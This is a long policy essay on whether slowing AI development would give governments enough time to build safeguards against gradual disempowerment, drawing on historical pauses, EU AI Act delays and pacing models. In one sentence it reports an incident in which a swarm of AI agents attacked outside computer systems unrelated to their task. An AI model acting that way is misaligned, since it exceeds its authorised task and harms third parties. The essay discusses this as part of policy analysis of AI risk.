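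Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more worried about waiting too long. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Someone who wanted only to maximise their expected lifespan would accept superintelligence immediately even at a 97% risk of death, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. His fuller models allow for safety research and for people's dislike of such gambles. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

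Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Hasty regulation may produce paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where citizens see less of it. Enforcement could require a control apparatus that remains after it is no longer needed. These last two outcomes would reduce citizens' influence, so a gradualist who cares about disempowerment has more reason than most to worry about how a pause is run.

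His preferred pause would suit engineers better than legislators. He assumes that safety work goes fastest in the first weeks and months after the new system exists, because researchers can finally examine it, and that progress slows after about a year. A law, however, protects nobody during consultation and drafting, only once it takes effect and officials enforce it. An 18-month pause might therefore capture most of the technical gains but end before the safeguards become law, unless somebody had drafted them beforehand.

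In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a programme that does not depend on a pause. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating the preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. In their view, institutions steady a society during upheaval and need serious reform to keep doing so. For example, they would respond to clinical trials that delay new medicines by asking how to make trials faster and more efficient. Others would either expect superintelligence to solve the problem or stop at pointing out the obstacle. They have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work on such questions.

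This is a sensible hedge, because reforms that begin now are useful at any speed. But the three researchers also expect slow human and organisational change to delay AI's effects. If they are wrong, reforms made at the usual speed of institutions will finish too late, and only a pause could have prevented that.

### Why preparation loses votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across American counties. They reported that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

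Such a good investment can still be bad politics for the governor who makes it. Suppose $10 million of flood defences would prevent $150 million of damage over 30 years. That averages $20 million per four-year term, twice the cost of the defences. But most terms have no flood, so voters see only the expense. The benefit goes to a later governor, who may not get credit for it either, because people tend not to notice damage that was prevented.

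In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a model to show that voters can have good reason to distrust spending on prevention, since they cannot easily tell a necessary sea wall from a favour to a contractor. They can judge relief more easily because the damage is visible. Where this distrust is the problem, a partial remedy is to have someone voters trust confirm that the preparation is needed and that it works.

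Safeguards against gradual disempowerment are harder to justify to the public than flood defences, because people know what a flood looks like and many have lived through one. If a rule requiring human review keeps citizens influential for another 20 years, they will notice slower loans and higher fees, but will never see the society they would have had without the rule. Even a danger with a known date can look imaginary afterwards. American businesses and agencies spent about $100 billion, by the Commerce Department's estimate, fixing software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted.

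### How institutions can get worse at preparing

Delay might also weaken the institutions that are supposed to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this could happen once AI systems help decide what governments pay attention to. Such systems promote whatever holds people's attention, so agencies spend their money and staff on the latest emergency. Analysts hired to forecast slow economic risks are moved to crisis work or leave in frustration, until the agency has no one who could plan ahead even if a minister asked. The values built into the AI systems also stay fixed while people's own values change, and by then few officials can challenge the built-in ones.

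The paper expresses the loss of capacity in an equation, which in words is:

*next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated to AI − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)*

An agency that delegates half of its decisions would lose 4% of its capacity a year if its planners stay busy and 13% if they sit idle. After a decade, it would have about two-thirds of its capacity left in the first case and a quarter in the second. On these figures, a ten-year slowdown in which officials waited for something to happen would leave them much less able to build safeguards than they were at the start.

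The figures deserve little trust. The equation has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can only fall, and the warning that it will eventually become too low to recover follows partly from that omission. The time this takes ranges from 8 to 50 years, depending on the assumptions. As historical support, the paper reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. But the paper uses its own classification of spending, and it reports the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending. The federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion would have been about 5%.

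The mechanism is still plausible, because skills fade with disuse and emergencies pull staff away from planning. The paper's main remedy also makes sense without the equation. It would give institutions that work on prevention a constitutionally protected budget, which legislators could change only by a supermajority. This would help protect funding for planning when a crisis takes up ministers' attention.

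### Lobbying and fading attention

A delay gives opponents of a safeguard more time to weaken it. A company that saves $5 million for each year without a rule can afford to pay lobbyists all year, while the people the rule would protect may each lose too little to bother writing to a legislator. Colorado's legislators first postponed their AI law and then replaced it with a lighter one, and the Chamber of Commerce has since asked for another year of delay. Slowing AI down would not remove this imbalance, because AI companies would probably remain rich and would have a strong interest in how the slowdown ended.

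Public attention to a problem tends to fade with time. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how people discover a problem with alarm, demand action, learn what a solution would cost, and gradually lose interest. Pandemic preparedness is a recent example. In September 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded most of it.

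A successful slowdown could make people lose interest faster. If new AI systems arrived less often and caused fewer shocks, the danger would seem to have passed, and people would be less willing to accept the drawbacks of slowing down. The incidents that draw attention also involve a different kind of danger from gradual disempowerment. One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind on pacing is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. That incident rightly made people worry about control of AI systems, but gradual disempowerment may never produce an event like it.

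### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU has recently given itself extra time to put one of the four safeguards into effect. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the Commission proposed it because member states had not done their part and companies needed time to adapt to complex rules. Many governments had missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the law. Without those authorities, the independent bodies that check high-risk systems could not start work.

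Technical standards were also late. They are supposed to turn the Act's requirements, such as that people must be able to oversee a system effectively, into something an engineer can build and test. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. foxxelabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* describes the Commission's first plan for the new start date. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were.

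Such a link would have spared companies from obeying rules that nobody had explained. But companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, so firms that did not want the duties could have gained from delays. The Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

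The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the purpose as ensuring that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the original deadline. Until that summer, companies could not be sure which deadline they had to meet.

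Critics faulted the Commission's plan for opposite reasons. The European consumer organisation BEUC called it deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of big technology companies, while CCIA, a lobby group for such companies, welcomed the delay but asked for bolder changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems. She regards the amendments as more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

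By 2026 there may have been no good alternative to a delay. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of*, thinks the August deadline was practically impossible to meet. But it became impossible because governments and standards bodies had not finished their work in the two years since the Act became law, even though they had a legal deadline, a published list of tasks and constant news coverage. This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that people will use a delay simply because they have one.

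The extension has some useful features. Orrick notes that the Commission must now ask for unified standards covering both the AI Act and older product laws, which should save companies from meeting two sets of requirements. But the exemption for most systems already on the market gives suppliers a reason to sell as much as possible before December 2027. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, more than nine years after the Commission first proposed the law.

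Officials have done some work since the summer. The European AI Board, which brings together the member states, met in September with an agenda covering enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between national regulators (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, held its second meeting on 16 November. It elected two co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the bodies writing the AI standards work more openly (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

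None of this is a finished standard, and a quarter of the 16-month extension had passed by 2 December 2026. It is too early to say whether the EU will waste the rest. Because the dates are now fixed, committee delays at least no longer postpone the duties automatically, but legislators could move the dates again.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have used a pause well at least once. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

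The researchers kept to the moratorium, as far as anyone knows. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the strength of the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for some work. NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

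This pause worked partly because its organisers kept the task small, concentrating on laboratory accidents and leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques, and a voluntary moratorium could do nothing about it. The public also had little part in the decision. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides a rare case of ordinary citizens using a pause to write rules for a technology. In 1976 the city stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with additional safeguards, and the city turned its advice into law.

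The second pause lasted longer and achieved less. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted between mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, though NIH later let ten resume. An advisory board and the National Academies of Sciences held meetings, and a consulting firm wrote a risk-benefit assessment of more than 1,000 pages. In December 2017 the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals and lifted the pause.

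In the years that followed, the review committee considered only a handful of projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2023 that the health department had no adequate standard for deciding which proposals to send to the committee. A new policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop on funding and asked for a replacement policy. Officials had used the three years to hold the meetings, write the reports and finish a framework, but most of the relevant research went unreviewed under that framework. A government can therefore meet every milestone of a pause and still end it with a weak safeguard.

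### Sixty years of factories

Britain had far longer to adapt to the factory system. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802 and banned the mills from employing children under nine in 1819, but it left enforcement largely to local magistrates, who did little. The Factory Act of 1833 created the first paid inspectors, but only four for the whole country. Workers could not legally form unions until 1824, and did not gain a right to compensation for accidents, regardless of fault, until 1897.

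The gains from industry were also slow to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The transition was gradual, though nobody had planned it that way for the workers' benefit, and it brought them little protection for two generations.

The pressure on Parliament changed more in the 1830s than the amount of time available did. Campaigners for a ten-hour day had organised across the textile towns, children had described their injuries to a parliamentary committee, and the threat of unrest had just forced Parliament to extend the vote. Although there were only four inspectors, their published reports showed how mill owners evaded the law, and reformers used this evidence to win stronger acts. For a society with limited time, an independent body that can enter workplaces and publish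 what it finds may be a better first step than a comprehensive law.

Factory workers kept their leverage while they waited, but people replaced by AI would lose theirs. Today's legislators should still need much less than 60 years, because they can start from two centuries of labour law, inspection and social insurance, whereas the reformers of 1802 had almost nothing to copy.

### What Anthropic's six weeks are for

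In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is one of the few deliberate delays so far by a leading AI company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wants the time mainly to secure its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

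Six weeks is a useful amount of time for these purposes. A hundred people can do about 12 person-years of work in that time, and the company can assign them to the task without asking anyone's permission. The delay also has a clearer purpose than most pauses, because Amodei has said what it is for and that it may continue if progress is poor.

The six-week delay gives parliaments almost no extra time. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and will start the postponed training run with better methods. The wider pace of development has hardly slowed either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown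 calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants legislation to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effects of these proposals. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is a real gain for engineers, but in Colorado it is only about long enough for a lender to complete two consecutive human reviews of a refused loan.

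Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI before democracies do. The essay's five principles for legislation all concern the dangers of AI models themselves: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing in general. He did address citizens' influence in June, when he proposed measures on jobs, legal advice and automated weapons, but he has not tied the extra time to any of them.

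### How much effort goes into institutions

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which helps implement the most ambitious AI law in the world, had about 125 staff that year. Anthropic recently reassigned nearly that many people from one set of projects to another. Colorado's legislators gave their attorney general staff time equivalent to two days' work a week.

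These figures measure different things, and writing laws doesn't require data centres, but serious preparation would cost very little in comparison. If ten large democracies each paid 100 people $200,000 a year to work full time on each of the four safeguards, those 4,000 people would cost $800 million a year, or one dollar for every $500 that the four companies invested. Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for wasting a slowdown. The greater difficulty is that hardly anybody has the job of designing an AI dividend or a test for human reviewers, and people with the necessary technical knowledge can earn far more at the companies.

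AI could do part of the work. A language model can compare the laws of 50 states in an afternoon or draft the clauses of a public wealth fund. That would help a small office catch up, but drafting was rarely the slowest step. Governments missed the AI Act's deadline for naming their authorities because ministers had to agree on who would be in charge, and faster drafting would not have resolved that.

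### What separates used time from wasted time

The outcome in these cases depended heavily on what stopped during the delay and what carried on.

| Delay | What stopped | What carried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Certain experiments | Other genetic research | Detailed safety rules |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Federal funding for some projects | Exempted, private and foreign work | A review process that few projects went through |
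| EU AI Act, 2026–28 | The legal duties | Sale and use of high-risk AI | Unfinished |
| Anthropic, 2026–27 | One training run | Other research, and rivals' training | Unfinished |

In the biology cases, scientists could not resume their experiments until rules existed, so the people with the most expertise had a strong reason to get them written. The AI Act gives companies the opposite incentive, because they can keep selling high-risk systems while the standards are missing and they save money until the duties apply. A gradualist should therefore prefer delaying the technology until the safeguard exists to delaying the safeguard until everybody is ready.

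When a technology is held back, people who want to resume work on it would like a safeguard quickly and may not care whether it is any good. The review of virus research shows this risk. An AI company waiting to train its next model might support a law on human review that required only a signature. Someone with no stake in the restart has to judge whether the safeguard works, based on evidence such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught, rather than on proof that a law has passed.

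A task also gets done more reliably when a particular body has to do it by a deadline that is hard to change. Berg's letter specified a committee and a conference. Programmers finished most of the repairs for the year 2000 on time partly because nobody could postpone the deadline. The AI Act had a deadline but depended on 27 governments and several standards committees, each of which could reasonably blame the others. A body with protected funding would be more likely to continue after public interest had faded, especially if it regularly published its findings, as the factory inspectors did.

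None of these cases closely matches a slowdown meant to preserve people's influence. The biologists were a small community who knew one another, largely depended on one source of money and mostly agreed on what an accident would look like. AI companies are among the richest in the world, they compete across borders, and a safeguard that preserved citizens' influence would reduce the companies' influence. Healy and Malhotra studied disasters that voters understood, so their result may understate the political difficulty of preparing for AI.

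The record is most relevant to safeguards that resemble laboratory rules, such as standards for human reviewers, tests with planted errors and equal access to AI in disputes with the government. These are fairly narrow, and experts could largely design them within a year or two if legislators gave them the job and made the next step in AI depend on their finishing it. A public wealth fund, or a law that keeps enough people in the army and the courts, is more like the Factory Acts. It takes money or power from people who want to keep it, so it needs organised support as well as time.

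## Matching the pace of AI to the time safeguards take to build

Even if nobody wastes a slowdown, it may end before a safeguard is ready. A safeguard's building time is the number of years from a serious proposal to its working in practice. Four precedents give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Safeguard | Serious proposal | Adoption | Working in practice | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
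| GDPR (EU privacy law) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | About 6 years |
| Norway's oil fund | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 | 13 years |
| US Social Security | January 1935 | August 1935 | January 1940 | 5 years |
| vTaiwan (online consultation) | December 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | About 2 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Companies have had to obey the GDPR since May 2018, but the EU's highest court did not rule on credit scores until 2023. Norway's parliament created the oil fund seven years after a government committee proposed it, and the government had no budget surplus to put into it for another six. Congress passed the Social Security Act only seven months after President Roosevelt's advisers recommended it, because the Depression had made the need obvious. The government did not pay the first monthly pension until 1940, because it first had to register millions of workers and collect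 their contributions.

vTaiwan began when a Taiwanese minister asked volunteer programmers for a way to consult the public online. In 2015 people used it to discuss Uber, and the government's rules of the following year drew on the results. It was quick partly because it needed no new law. For the same reason, officials were free to ignore it, and they have used it much less since about 2018.

The average is about six and a half years. That is probably optimistic, because the table contains only successes. It leaves out cases like national health insurance, which President Truman proposed in 1945 and the United States still does not have.

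### Is there enough time?

A safeguard is built in time if

*years available × share of them used ≥ building time*

Suppose a safeguard takes seven years of work to build. If only five years are available, it will be late even if people use all of them. If fifteen years are available, it will still be late if people use 30% of that time (4.5 years), but it will be ready if they use 50% (7.5 years).

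In the AI Futures Project's scenario without a slowdown, superintelligence arrives in 2030, so only a safeguard that can be built as quickly as vTaiwan would be ready. A slowdown until 2040 would leave about 13 years from the end of 2026, and people would have to use 54% of that time to build a safeguard that takes seven years.

But the time available ends when citizens lose the leverage to pass reforms. That could happen well before superintelligence, since few Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s even in the slowed-down scenario. If citizens lose that leverage in 2035, they have eight years and would have to use 88% of that time to build the safeguards.

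People will lose their leverage over time. A safeguard can still be incomplete when that leverage is gone, provided it is already law and has people who can defend it, such as trained staff or citizens who already receive a payment. The GDPR took six years to go from proposal to operation and Social Security took five, but adoption took four years for the GDPR and only seven months for Social Security. Legislators can therefore gain time by passing the main law early and working out the details afterwards.

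The test is lenient in one respect, because it counts all years equally. If officials work on a safeguard for two years and then drop it for three, the experts may have left and the draft may be out of date by the time they return.

### What to build first

Rearranging the test gives a starting date:

*latest year to start = year leverage runs out − (building time ÷ share of time used)*

If leverage runs out in 2035 and people use half of their time, a fund that takes as long as Norway's should have started in 2009, a law like the GDPR in 2023 and a pension scheme like Social Security in 2025. A programme like vTaiwan could start as late as 2031. Governments can make up some of the lost time by using existing systems and rules. The United States, for example, could pay an AI dividend through Social Security and copy Norway's rules for managing the money.

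The formula is a reason to start with the safeguards that take longest to build. Protections for citizens' leverage should come even earlier, because they extend the time available to build the others. If secure elections, independent courts and a ban on autonomous weapons in policing preserved that leverage until 2038, there would be three more years to build every other safeguard. These protections are also fairly easy to adopt now.

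Rules for sharing AI wealth should come next, since they take a long time to build and are safest if they are in place before the money arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to hurry. It lists a "veil of ignorance" among the reasons some opportunities close early. While no company or country knows whether it will own the most valuable AI, each has some reason to agree to share the proceeds, but that reason will be much weaker for whoever ends up owning it.

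Standards for human reviewers can come next because they take less time to develop. Civic tools have the latest deadline, but there is little reason to wait, since they are cheap and could help citizens monitor the other work.

### Amodei's five principles

Governments could also avoid running out of time by letting AI advance only as fast as safeguards are built. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, and focuses on existential risk.

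In November 2026 Amodei outlined a pacing law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, likens this to bank supervision.

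The fourth principle, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. For the fifth principle, pacing the frontier in general, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers to have an agency block models that reach certain capability thresholds without safety and security to match, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh points out that this would come close to a licence to train.

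Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A federal minimum would leave states room to experiment, as Colorado and California have done in regulating automated decisions.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only by "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Parekh notes that OpenAI's plan gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement.

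### Milestones for institutions

Amodei's thresholds depend on the safety and security of models. A company could therefore meet all of them while human reviewers still missed half of an AI system's errors and no citizen had received a dividend. If new models passed their tests quickly, legislators would gain little time to build safeguards.

A pacing law could add milestones for institutions. For example, companies might not be allowed to train models beyond the next threshold until the people who review benefit decisions catch 80% of planted errors and a public wealth fund makes its first payment. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) comes close to this idea. It describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions, but adds that nobody yet knows how this would work in practice.

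Milestones also need a sensible order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy framework for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating the prerequisites. A list of milestones could have the same flaw. For example, an agency must hire auditors and choose which errors to plant before anyone can test reviewers.

### What the pacing models count

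Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can limit both the danger from AI and the delay in developing it. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan allows another 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped, for a total of 30 months.

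An AI company in the model divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Without it, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the government allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes them about three months with all of the company's computing power, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months:

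*17.2 months needed ÷ 30 months available ≈ 0.57*

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

One workable policy is for the company to spend a year on safety alone and then develop AI at the original speed. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. But customers get no service for 30 months.

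Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules, that its computing power grows regardless, and that the rival's only effect is to limit the time available. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

The model includes only safety research, which a company can speed up with more chips. Extra chips would not have helped 27 European governments name their regulators on time. A safeguard that takes seven years to build would need at least four and a half years of work before Gan's 30 months begin.

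Gan also shows that a wasted slowdown can do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, one slowdown in the model raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous AI system.

Other models estimate how much time particular rules would gain, but they also leave out institutions. Lifland estimates that applying Amodei's waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain a year, which they want governments to use to set up something more durable. If safeguards take seven years to build, the waiting period would provide at most 6% of that time and the cap about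 14%.

A government that wants more time has to accept uncertainty about either how long AI will be delayed or how well people will be protected when it arrives. In Gan's model, a rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power also fixes when new AI arrives, but the danger may turn out to be high. Under a ceiling on danger, the delay depends on safety research, and lasts 25 months instead of 12 if that research is half as productive as expected. Similarly, legislators know how long they have under a fixed delay, but they might not finish a safeguard in that time. Holding AI back until the safeguard is in place avoids this risk but could delay AI indefinitely. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) favours limits that adapt as people learn how dangerous a technology is, and finds that they are robust to differences in what companies want and how they learn.

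### Taxes and income support that start automatically

In June Amodei observed that AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act. Legislators could avoid falling behind by passing a law early that takes effect only when the economy changes. Citizens would then need the leverage to win a vote now, rather than after many of them had lost their jobs.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a bill in the House of Representatives would tax AI companies to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Barrientos reports in *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job* that OpenAI has proposed benefits that start automatically when job losses reach set levels.

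The framework from Anthropic, Amodei's company, also ties support for workers to the severity of job losses. At 10% unemployment, for instance, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance. If jobs disappeared faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would back rules requiring all firms to replace workers more gradually. But people would still have to judge when to move to the next level of support, and a government under pressure from AI companies could delay that decision.

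American unemployment insurance already expands automatically in recessions, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that it is meant to cover temporary job loss. Under the main rule for extended benefits, for example, a state pays extra weeks if at least 5% of insured workers are claiming and this rate is at least 20% above its average in the same months of the previous two years. If the rate jumped from 2% to 8% and stayed there, the extra weeks would stop after two years, even though just as many people would be out of work.

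A trigger for lasting job losses should therefore use a fixed level and apply whether or not AI caused the losses. Otherwise, the cause of every redundancy could be disputed. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* likewise argues for general support rather than a special scheme for coders. A good measure might be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, which was about 80% in the United States in 2025. Unlike the unemployment rate, it takes account of people who have given up looking for work. A law could impose a 10% levy on AI profits once that share had stayed below 75% for six months, and add ten points to the levy for each further five-point fall.

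Legislators can still cancel an automatic measure. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive health insurance plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. A government could also interfere with the statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Using several statistics, some from outside the government, would make interference harder. Starting small payments before the threshold is reached would make the measure harder to cancel, since people defend money they already receive more readily than money they might get one day.

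### Expiry dates and progress reports

An expiry date could reassure people who fear that a slowdown would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI. Even so, a temporary limit may be easier to pass, and its expiry makes legislators review it.

The result depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a slowdown ends on a fixed date, companies that dislike the safeguards can wait it out. If it ends only when the country meets its milestones, a government that enjoys controlling AI could prolong it by never meeting them. A reasonable compromise would end the slowdown early once the milestones are met, and otherwise on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to extend it.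 The safeguards should not expire, because citizens might no longer have the leverage to renew them.

An independent body also has to report whether the country is making progress. Britain's Climate Change Committee, set up under the Climate Change Act 2008, does this every year for climate policy, and the government must respond to its reports. In 2022 campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's climate strategy did not contain enough detail to comply with the Act. A similar body for AI could report how many planted errors reviewers caught, how much of the state's revenue came from AI and how many citizens had received a dividend. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would check only safety practices.

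### Can officials and companies game the milestones?

Some pacing proposals would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval, and regulators might favour some companies over others. Westover would rather slow AI down now, for example by banning AI research that uses models less than six months old.

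Institutional milestones are often easier to check. An auditor can ask 1,000 randomly chosen people whether they received their dividend. But officials could still cheat. Suppose an office's 100 reviewers catch half of all errors on average, while its ten best catch 85%. If the office chooses those ten for the test, it passes an 80% milestone even though its reviewers as a whole miss half of the errors. The auditor should therefore choose the reviewers at random and give no warning. Keeping the slowdown in force while a result is in dispute would also help, because nobody could then gain time by arguing.

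### Will rivals wait?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. In the model, racing can remain a stable outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. This is a reason to make pacing rules compulsory for all companies in a country, but other countries would not have to follow them.

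Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because fewer and fewer advances are left to copy. If both agree to pause, their computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly broke the agreement after two years could draw level in less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond, and both would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

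In Gan's main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months before monitoring costs more than it is worth. Matching safety research in both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but all are far below seven years. This is a serious problem for *AI 2040*, which includes a five-year pause. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would probably last longer, because a country that cheated could not catch up so quickly.

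A badly designed limit in one country could increase the danger. Gan finds that if the rival keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most at the dangerous final stage, when the rival can catch up. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research throughout lowers the chance to 41%.

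Rivals limit how long a slowdown can last, but they are no reason to postpone most safeguards. A country can test its human reviewers or set up a wealth fund while its AI companies work at full speed. Building safeguards early leaves less to do during a slowdown.

### Who controls the pace?

An agency with the power to stop a company from training its next model can also use that power to reward the government's friends. Leaving the decision to the industry is also risky. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. A slowdown could preserve the company's lead.

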